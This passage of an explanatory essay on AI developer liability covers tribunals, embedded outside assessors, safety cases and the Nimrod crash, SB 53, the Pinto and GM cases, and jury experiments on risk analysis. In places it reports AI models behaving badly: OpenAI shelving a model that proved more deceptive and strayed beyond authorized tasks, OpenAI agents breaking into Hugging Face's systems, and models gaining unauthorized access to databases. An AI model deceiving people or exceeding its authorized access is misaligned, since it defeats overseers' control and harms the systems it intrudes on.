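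A specialist tribunal would go further by replacing the jury. Judges in England already decide almost all civil claims without one, and those in the Technology and Construction Court have experience of technical disputes. English judges can also sit with an expert assessor who advises them, as the Admiralty Court does with experienced mariners. Replacing the jury would be harder in the United States, where the Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in most federal suits for damages, and state constitutions generally contain similar rights.

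Since 1988, Congress has required most people claiming vaccine injuries to apply first to a federal program in which judicial officers called special masters, rather than juries, decide whether a vaccine caused the injury. The special masters do not decide whether the manufacturer was careless, so the program is a better model for strict liability than for judging safety cases. Special masters also hear many similar claims, while a tribunal for AI catastrophes might go years without a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a single national tribunal would also give up an advantage of the tort system, which is that the industry may find many courts in different states harder to influence than a single agency.

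### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can examine a developer's safety work before anything goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues say a good reviewer needs expertise in frontier AI and in risk assessment, time to examine a safety case in depth, the power to demand information, and access to the model. A court can order disclosure, but it usually lacks the expertise and the time. Assessors inside a company can have both, but the company controls what they see.

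Two developers expanded such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

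OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These assessors are especially useful to a court because they form their opinions before anyone knows the outcome. If an assessor had written before Larkfield's release that the tests were inadequate without hacking tools, nobody could dismiss the criticism as hindsight. If the assessor had found the tests reasonable, Larkfield would have better evidence than an expert hired for the trial could provide. Unlike a private certifier whose approval earns legal protection, an assessor would not decide the case, so the hospitals could still challenge the report.

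But the companies choose the assessors and can narrow what they examine. Like other independent experts, the assessors depend on the companies for access and might be reluctant to testify against them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a plaintiff suing either company could be unable to use one of the few groups qualified to criticize it as an expert witness. The redactions could easily cover details that matter in court, such as how a safeguard failed.

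A judge could let approved experts read the unredacted report, as with other trade secrets. The agreements would be more useful to courts if they also required assessors to keep their notes and unredacted drafts and allowed the assessors to testify about what they saw.

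## Whether the documents become defensive paperwork

A safety case can satisfy everyone who signs it without making the system any safer. If courts or legislatures reward developers for good documents, some developers may spend money on documents that they should have spent on making the model safer. Safety engineers have argued about this problem for years, and the example they cite most often is a British military aircraft.

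### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and caught fire on a hot air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger, and the bay had no fire suppression system.

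Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the plane carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot air duct, H73, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

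People who worked on the plane could have corrected some of this. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a British regulator's guide that uses the Nimrod as a warning, mentions that the fleet had about 30 leaks from fuel couplings in 1988 and was still having one every two weeks in 2006. Experience in service had also shown that fuel could spill from a valve during midair refueling, run back along the outside of the plane and seep in through the joints. But the staff at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, very few of them knew it existed, and it could be seen in full only on a single computer terminal at a BAE site.

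Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. He concluded that if the people responsible had done it with proper care, they would have found and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would not have been lost.

BAE and the ministry wrote the Nimrod safety case because a regulation required one, and BAE charged for the work. They were not trying to win a lawsuit. A safety case can therefore turn into paperwork even when nobody is preparing for a lawsuit, and a legal reward for finishing one would add another reason to finish it quickly. But Nimrod is only one example, famous because it went so badly, and Haddon-Cave found other causes too, including budget cuts and the age of the fleet.

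### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how they were written. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called them invaluable when used properly. His review recommended that the armed forces write their own instead of paying contractors, that each type of aircraft have one concise document backed by one list of risks, and that the people who fly and repair the aircraft play a major part in writing it. He also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and the old name encouraged people to assume safety. Each document would have to provide reasonable confirmation that the operator had reduced risks as far as was reasonably practicable. This test is close to the negligence standard because it takes into account the cost of further precautions.

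The review listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, several of which would matter in court. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices. The reports gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors paid more attention to whether the authors had followed the right process than to whether the argument was correct. A jury could easily mistake such a document for evidence of care, especially if nobody helped it find the part that mattered.

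These complaints had already arisen in other industries. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Britain adopted the recommendations only in part. The Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case" and defines it almost as before. According to its manual, the documents are too often stores of evidence with no argument linking that evidence to the claim that the aircraft is safe. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied the attitudes of air force personnel in 2010–2011 and again in 2016. They found that the early obstacles to change included a shortage of safety expertise, habitual rule-breaking and fear of litigation.

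### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aerospace engineering who has helped investigate several major accidents, thinks the trouble starts with what a safety case asks people to do. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. She explained her objection the same year in testimony after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which appears on the MIT Energy Initiative's site as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. She had helped write a presidential commission's report that recommended safety cases for offshore drilling, but had reservations about that recommendation.

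Leveson's argument rests on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already wants to reach. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. They will not usually search for evidence against it, and they may ignore any that turns up. Over time the organization puts its effort into proving the system safe and neglects designing it to be safe, which Leveson calls a "paperwork culture". She adds that arguing for a system's safety after it is built cannot make it safe.

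Inability arguments for AI models are especially prone to this bias. Their evidence is that a model failed at a dangerous task, but a capable model may also fail if the test is half-hearted. Testers who hope for a failure can stop when they get one, while those who expect the model to be dangerous will write better prompts, connect more tools and try again.

The bias is probably also stronger once a developer has paid for training. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final. If they discover a serious problem, a redesign may cost too much, so they make the best excuse the evidence allows. A developer that has spent $100 million or more on computing power for one model would be under similar pressure.

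The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They acknowledge that existing work on frontier AI uses rigorous tests, but warn that because it neglects the development stage, it could become "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

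Leveson's preferred examples include the US Navy's submarine safety program. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average. When she testified, the program had lost none in the 48 years since it began. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant who had helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator, doubts that the comparison helps. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he argues that detailed rules can work for submarines because one organization runs them and there are only a few designs. Offshore platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. Frontier AI resembles the platforms more than the submarines, since several companies build the models and the designs change within months. Wilkinson's argument is therefore also a reason not to rely on fixed rules alone for AI, but it doesn't address confirmation bias.

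### Whether safety cases work

Leveson also said there was surprisingly little evidence that regulating through safety cases is effective. Nine years later, three researchers at York, the university most closely associated with the method, largely agreed. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the method's value poor and warned that the field risked a crisis of legitimacy.

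Habli and colleagues describe the most thorough earlier review, which examined claims about safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods and that they offer a practical way to establish due diligence. The second claim matters most in court. But the review relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases and turned out well, and Habli and colleagues regard these as little more than detailed anecdotes.

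A proper test of safety cases would be hard to run because major accidents are rare, companies do not like to share their safety cases, and no company would pay to make the same system safe twice so that researchers could compare methods. Most other safety activities are hard to test for the same reasons. Habli and colleagues therefore ask whether safety cases do more good than other uses of the same money. They also argue that a useless safety case can do harm, because it probably takes money from other safety work and may mislead engineers about what good practice is.

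Wilkinson gives more weight to a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations systematically. Opinions on whether it had improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that it was worth the cost. Wilkinson also disputes the claim in Leveson's paper that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He writes that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support the claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules reduced accidents.

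Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for showing that those risks are acceptable. This suggestion fits poorly with most of the liability proposals, because a developer that hopes to win a lawsuit or earn a liability shield has to use its safety case to show that its risks are acceptable.

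Current evidence gives a court good reason to believe that writing a safety case can help a company notice hazards, particularly if the company has never looked for them systematically. But the evidence does not justify inferring that a system is safer than a competitor's because it has a safety case.

### What a polished document is worth under each liability rule

The temptation to produce mere paperwork depends on what the law rewards. The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to compare the rules.

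A developer is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance per year of causing an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $8 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4 percent. A polished safety document costs $1 million a year and does not change the risk. The safeguard prevents 0.6% × $2 billion = $12 million of expected damage a year, which is more than its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula. This example assumes that the developer pays for all the damage if it loses in court, and it leaves out legal fees.

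| Liability rule | Yearly cost with the document alone | Yearly cost with the safeguard | When the safeguard is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts weigh the document as evidence | $1m + $20m × *q* | $8.8m | *q* is above 39% |
| Publishing the document earns a shield | $1m | $9m, including the document | Never |
| A reviewer must approve the document | $1m + $14m × *r* | $9m, including the document | *r* is above about 57% |
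| Strict liability | $21m, or $20m without the document | $16m | The developer's assets are above about $1,333m |

In the first row, *q* is the chance that a developer with the document but no safeguard loses in court after an accident. If courts mistakenly rule against a developer with the safeguard 10 percent of the time, its expected cost is $8 million + 0.4% × $2,000 million × 10% = $8.8 million. The document alone is cheaper if it brings *q* below 39 percent.

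Suppose that a careless developer with no document would lose 70 percent of its cases. Its expected liability is then $14 million a year, and it should buy the safeguard. If a document lowered its chance of losing to 50 percent, its total cost would be $11 million, and it should still buy the safeguard. If the document halved the chance to 35 percent, the total would fall to $8 million, and the developer would skip the safeguard. An evidence rule therefore preserves the incentive to buy the safeguard reasonably well unless the document impresses juries very easily, which is more likely when the plaintiff cannot afford a competent expert.

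The document is also worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one. A developer with the safeguard has only $0.8 million of expected liability left to avoid, which is less than the document costs. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a careful developer already has most of the evidence and could write the document for less.

A rule that shields developers from liability in exchange for publishing the documents gives the worst result. Illinois SB 3444 comes close to this rule, but under its exception for recklessness, a developer that knew about the danger and skipped the safeguard anyway could still be held liable. For all other developers, the safeguard costs $8 million and does not reduce what they would owe in court.

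The third row adds a reviewer who notices the missing safeguard with probability *r*. A developer that fails the review has no protection and loses 70 percent of its cases, so the document alone costs $1 million plus *r* × $14 million. The document and the safeguard together cost $9 million, so adding the safeguard saves money only if *r* is above 8/14, or about 57 percent. For the Nimrod, where the independent adviser did not open the reports, *r* was close to zero.

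This assumes that a developer cannot fix the problem and apply again. If it could, it would do better to submit the document without the safeguard and add the safeguard only if the reviewer objected. That would cost, on average, $1 million plus *r* × $8 million, which is less than $9 million unless the reviewer catches every missing safeguard. To remove this advantage when *r* is 50 percent, a failed review would have to cost the developer another $8 million, perhaps through a delayed launch.

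Under strict liability the document has no effect on who pays, so the developer compares an expected cost of $16 million with the safeguard to $20 million without it, and buys the safeguard. Weil wants this result when he complains that labs would otherwise ask which boxes to check. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets are below about $1,333 million, the safeguard reduces its expected payments by less than the $8 million it costs, and the developer will take the risk. The numbers also support Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence can do better here. If courts always held a careless developer liable and excused a careful one 90 percent of the time, the safeguard would be worth buying for any developer with assets above about $833 million. That advantage shrinks as courts get worse at telling careful developers from careless ones.

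Paperwork would be less attractive if the safeguard were cheaper or if the calculation included lost business. If the safeguard cost only $3 million, the thresholds for *q* and *r* would fall to 14 and 21 percent, so even mediocre courts and reviewers could make developers adopt cheap precautions. A disaster would also drive away customers, whatever a court decided. Under the publication shield, the safeguard would be worth its cost to a developer that expected to lose more than $1,333 million of business in an accident. The largest AI companies might well lose that much. A smaller company with little business to lose would have the strongest reason to rely on the document.

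### The first year of published frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, described its own framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 19, 2025). Anthropic welcomed the law partly because it let developers decide how to carry out their safety measures.

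At the biggest companies, the law probably changed the documents more than the work behind them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Making existing practice a legal duty can stop companies from quietly abandoning it, but is unlikely to bring much immediate improvement.

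SB 53 also does not make it easy to tell whether companies do what they have written. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a longer assessment published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and tries to check their claims. Singer and his co-authors think this is a critical first step, but that California still has to become better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious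 incidents. They consider some questions unsettled, including how detailed the frameworks should be. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

The report also notes that over the same year AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These incidents do not prove that the frameworks were useless, because the models were more capable than those of 2025 and nobody knows what the companies would have done without a published framework. Better evidence would come from cases in which following a document would have put the developer at a disadvantage.

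### A dropped promise and a shelved model

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" later cited that decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

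A critic can say that the promise lasted only until the company might have had to keep it. A defender can answer that pausing alone may do little good if competitors carry on, and that a company should openly withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep. On either view, the framework is a weak constraint. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The old version would still be useful in a negligence suit, because a plaintiff could argue that the company itself once thought a careful developer would pause. If a liability shield depended only on following the current framework, the old promise would not count.

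OpenAI provides the best evidence that the documents can be more than defensive paperwork. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

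If OpenAI had treated its tests as paperwork, it would have released the model. Its decision shows that an internal standard can stop a launch at one of the largest developers, even when competitors are close behind. It does not show why the company followed the standard. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had already faced public criticism that summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The delay was also short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test of the standard would be a model that customers liked and that failed only on a remote catastrophic risk.

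OpenAI acted on test results and a standard for judging them, and nothing in these reports suggests that it acted because of a safety case. To judge whether a developer's documents are more than paperwork, a court could likewise ask whether the developer has ever delayed, limited or canceled a release because of what its tests found. A developer that has written many safety cases, all of them favorable, may be very careful, or it may reach a favorable conclusion whatever the evidence.

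### Reviewers who try to break the argument

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem and propose to counter it with someone who wants to find mistakes. Wilkinson says the British and Australian offshore regimes require regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason, and he criticizes Leveson for paying too little attention to that challenge. He adds that those regulators seem to have had better pay and higher status than their American counterparts. He also considers the Nimrod a poor guide to safety cases in general, because the regime around it was badly flawed.

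The authors can do some of the challenging themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that they search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. For Larkfield's inability argument, one defeater would be that criminals might connect the model to hacking tools, and the company could have resolved it only by running that test. Some doubts will remain, but reviewers can see them. This should help, but the people searching still hope to find nothing. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

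In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyer is committed to challenging the safety case, but only after the accident. A regulator, certifier or internal assessor who is competent and free to object could have a missing safeguard installed before anyone is hurt. QinetiQ held the title of independent adviser but did not read the reports.

A legislature that offers a shield could test its reviewers by having experts write realistic safety cases with a serious flaw in each, mixing them with genuine ones, and counting how many flaws each reviewer catches. A reviewer that caught 17 out of 20 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 percent, which lies above the 57 percent needed in the invented example. For a reviewer that caught 16, the interval would extend just below 57 percent. The test would be imperfect because the planted flaws would be ones that somebody had already thought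 of, but it would still provide more information about a certifier than its written plan could.

### Checking that the developer did what it wrote

Another reply is that someone should compare the document with what the company does. SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to do this every year. An auditor could easily have found that Larkfield promised two weeks of outside testing and allowed four days. These checks require less expertise than judging the argument, and they make it risky for a company to publish a good plan and ignore it.

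They would not have revealed that Larkfield's 20 percent limit had no justification. The railway inspector described this weakness to Lord Cullen, and Haddon-Cave found it again in the air force. An audit can confirm that a company followed its safety case exactly, even when the safety case misses the main danger.

If the only offense is failing to follow the safety document, companies will promise less in it. A lawyer would advise a company to replace "two weeks of outside testing" with "outside testing as appropriate", and an auditor could then find no violation. A liability shield would need a rule like SB 1047's requirement that promises be specific, and someone with the power to reject vague documents.

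### Penalties for false statements

The law can also punish developers that lie. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements in SB 53 disclosures may now lead to civil liability. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, too small to matter much in the invented example. If the developer falsely claimed to have the safeguard and the state was certain to catch it, one penalty would raise the cost of the document alone from $1 million to $2 million, while installing the safeguard would still cost $9 million with a publication shield.

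Losing the shield would be a much stronger penalty. The developer would then face $14 million a year in expected liability if plaintiffs could always prove the lie, and the safeguard would be worth its cost if they could prove it more than about 57 percent of the time. The threshold is the same for the reviewer, but plaintiffs may reach it more easily. After an accident, they can demand the company's records, question its staff under oath and concentrate on the one safeguard that failed, while a reviewer has to consider every safeguard before release.

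In the Nimrod case, penalties for lying might have deterred BAE from hiding the number of open hazards at the handover, but they would have done nothing about the ministry officials who sincerely rated the fatal hazard tolerable. SB 53 has the same limit, because it excuses statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The excuse is fair to honest companies, but it does little about confirmation bias, since people affected by it believe what they write. A plaintiff in a negligence suit, however, has to prove only that a careful developer would have looked harder, not that anyone lied.

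## Whether fear of lawsuits makes developers investigate and write less

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can lead a company to reduce its exposure to lawsuits instead of the danger itself. If a company tests a model thoroughly and records the results, a plaintiff may later use them to prove negligence, so the company may prefer to test less or write less. The memo about hacking tools by Larkfield's engineer gave the company a chance to fix the problem, but it was also some of the hospitals' best evidence.

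Testing less is worse than writing less, because a company can't act on a danger it hasn't found. If engineers find a danger but discuss it only in person, the company can still act on it, though it may lose that knowledge when they leave.

Negligence law discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent, because it holds a developer liable for risks it should have discovered. But punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which are hard to prove against a company that did not know of the danger. Illinois SB 3444 would give developers even more reason to stay ignorant, because its liability shield covers negligent developers but not reckless ones. A court might treat avoiding an obvious test as reckless, but the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer suspected a problem.

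### When skipping a test is cheaper

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A $500,000 test would reveal the flaw, and delaying the launch to fix it would cost $40 million. Testing the model and fixing any flaw would cost $4.5 million on average. Releasing it untested would cause $5 million in damage on average, so a careful company would run the test.

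Now suppose jurors are unsure whether a careful company would have run the test, so a developer that skipped it loses in court only half the time after an accident. Its expected liability is then $2.5 million, and skipping the test is cheaper than testing and fixing.

If the developer ran the test, recorded the flaw and released the model anyway, it would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over an accident. Its expected liability would then be 5% × $1 billion = $50 million, so it would rather pay $40 million for the fix. The record gives the developer a strong reason to fix a flaw it has found, but for the same reason the developer would rather not run the test.

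If the fix cost only $10 million, testing and fixing would cost $1.5 million on average, and the developer would run the test. Fear of lawsuits is therefore most likely to deter developers from running tests whose results would be expensive to act on, such as a test that could stop a launch.

### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

Many people learned from the Ford Pinto case that a company should not write down what a life is worth. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because its cost-benefit analysis showed that the changes would be unprofitable. The magazine also printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). An $11 change to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. It would prevent 180 burn deaths, valued at $200,000 each, as well as 180 serious injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, a total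 benefit of $49.5 million.

Ford's engineers wrote their 1973 analysis about fires after rollovers, in response to a proposed federal rule, according to Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). It is usually described as a decision that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn in rear-end crashes and pay their families. But the title of Ford's table refers to a rollover test, and the table covers 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the number of Pintos. The analysis came a year after the crash in the best-known Pinto lawsuit, but Ford meant it for regulators and did not discuss tort liability in it, according to WardsAuto's summary of research by the law professor Gary Schwartz.

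In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, the burned boy, $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 1981 because managers knew the crash test results and still went ahead without cheap fixes. The court cited a different cost document, a report managers had discussed in April 1971 on the savings from delaying changes to fuel systems. Viscusi writes that the rollover analysis was also used in court to portray Ford as callous, but the appeals court gave other reasons for finding malice.

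The Pinto's overall record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) repeats figures from Schwartz of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 per million small cars in general. Another analysis, which covered only fires in rear-end crashes, put the Pinto's death rate about a fifth above that of comparable cars.

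*Grimshaw* gives companies some reason to fear their own tests, since the case for punitive damages would have been much weaker without Ford's. But according to the court, engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest a prototype that failed, and Ford did not. Writing less down would not have fully protected Ford, because Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, told the jury what senior managers had known. He also described private conversations in which two engineers complained that management would not pay for changes.

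### Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, ran two experiments to test whether jurors punish a company for analyzing a risk. He reported the first, with 489 people eligible for jury service, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), and a follow-up with 206 people in *Punitive Damages*.

Participants read about a carmaker that could have changed an electrical system for $400 per vehicle. This would have cost $40 million in total and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved, but the company made the change only after people had died. In the scenario, courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand.

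| What the company did before the accident | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the compensation amount | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
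| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most discouraging for anyone who wants companies to study risks. The company used the government's method, and the change it analyzed failed the cost-benefit test, yet the median award was ten times as high as when the company did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point and chose a larger number to send a message.

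But having no analysis did little to protect the company, since 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it. A company that explained its analysis well did no worse than one that had none, and may have done slightly better. With roughly 100 people in each group, though, the gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun doubts that the results reflect hindsight bias, because every participant knew that the accident had happened. Jurors may instead think it is worse to accept a death knowingly. If so, the awards reflect a moral view that many people would defend, and better explanations of probability would not change that view.

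MacCoun also notes that Viscusi tested individuals, while real jurors deliberate. Deliberation may not help the company. A book by Viscusi and others, which Feigenson reviews in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, describes about twenty experiments, in which deliberation made punitive awards larger and less predictable. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the book for error and overreaching.

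The experiments are only a partial guide to how jurors would treat a safety case. Participants did not have to decide whether the company had been careless, which is the question a safety case is supposed to help with. A safety case also usually compares a risk with a limit, without putting a price on lives. The experiments most closely resemble a case where a developer records why an expensive safeguard was not worth buying.

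Real verdicts partly fit the experiments. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fuel fire burned six people, an award later cut to about $1 billion. The plaintiffs used a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that with a proper value for each life, the benefit would have been about $77 per car, enough to justify moving the tank. However, he draws his examples from lawsuits that companies lost, and a company that analyzes a danger and fixes it is less likely to face one.

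### How General Motors told its staff to write

The evidence that fear of lawsuits makes companies write less is stronger than the evidence that it makes them test less. In 2014, General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could stop the airbags from working. In an internal memo, later published with a federal settlement, the company told staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports. These included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". In another memo, it discouraged employees who drove company cars from calling a problem a safety issue or a lawsuit waiting to happen.

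The company had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and officials had classified the fault as a matter of "convenience". The company counted 13 deaths, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had approved 50 death claims. Viscusi found no sign that the company had weighed the switch's risk to life against the cost of fixing it. He thinks fear of litigation probably helped create this culture but concedes that nobody has proved the link.

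In *Ford Hid SUV Rollover Evidence For Decades*, the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, alleges that Ford's lawyers collected more than 100 engineering documents about the Bronco II before production and told engineers to "sanitize" them because they expected lawsuits. It also alleges that about half of the key documents disappeared. A court can punish a company for destroying evidence once the company expects a lawsuit, but can rarely punish it for never writing something down.

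### Requiring tests or protecting their results

Legislatures can require developers to test, can protect the results from plaintiffs, or can make liability independent of what the developer knew. These rules have very different effects in the example of the hidden flaw.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | Does it fix a flaw that costs $40 million to fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | No | No |
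| Plaintiffs may not use test results | No | No |
| The law requires the test, but plaintiffs may not use the results | Yes | No |
| The law requires the test, and plaintiffs may use the results | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes |

If plaintiffs cannot use the results, a developer that knows about the flaw still loses in court only half the time. Its expected liability for releasing the flawed model is $25 million, which is less than the cost of the fix. Protecting the results therefore removes the financial incentive to fix the flaw.

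The example assumes the developer cares only about money and the test is never wrong. Many engineers will insist on fixing a danger once they know about it, whatever a court would do. Real tests also produce many false alarms. A company that investigates a hundred warnings and sensibly dismisses 99 has written 99 memos that could look terrible after an accident. This is the best argument for some protection, because careful companies will have more such memos than careless ones.

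Under a duty to test, such as the one SB 1047 would have imposed, the developer still designs the test, so a developer that fears the result can use weak prompts or stop early. The duty works better if someone else can repeat the test, or if outside testers choose part of it. Testing also costs money even when a model is plainly harmless, so a legislature would have to limit the duty to models that could do serious damage.

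Under strict liability, a developer gains little by staying ignorant, because it must pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. But its records could still support punitive damages, which gives it a reason to write less. It also cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of damages beyond its assets adds little reason to investigate.

### Protection for reports to government

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower kind of protection. Developers would report test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses to government. They would share information about risks with independent experts and other developers that report, but only government would see commercially sensitive details about how they build their models.

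Kolt and colleagues recognize that reporting could expose a developer to lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If the law required reporting, they would add a safe harbor against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework".

That wording protects a developer from liability for reporting, but not for the conduct it reports. Suppose Larkfield had told a government agency before release that hacking tools raised its model's success rate to 45 percent. Nobody could have sued it for sending the report, but the hospitals could still have sued it for releasing the model. Kolt and colleagues do not specify whether the hospitals could use the report as evidence. If the hospitals could, Larkfield would still have a reason to avoid the test. If they could not, the law would need to keep the original test logs available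 to them, because otherwise a company could hide evidence by sending it to the government.

Reporting the results to an agency, rather than keeping them secret, lets an official learn about the danger in time to act. But that only helps if the agency has the expertise to understand the report and the power to demand a fix. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may lack both, and that developers may report inaccurately. They suggest penalties for false reports and checks by independent auditors.

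### Privilege for internal safety reviews

A privilege is a rule that lets someone keep certain information out of a lawsuit. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patient care. The court reasoned that doctors would not criticize one another frankly if plaintiffs could read what they said. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege.

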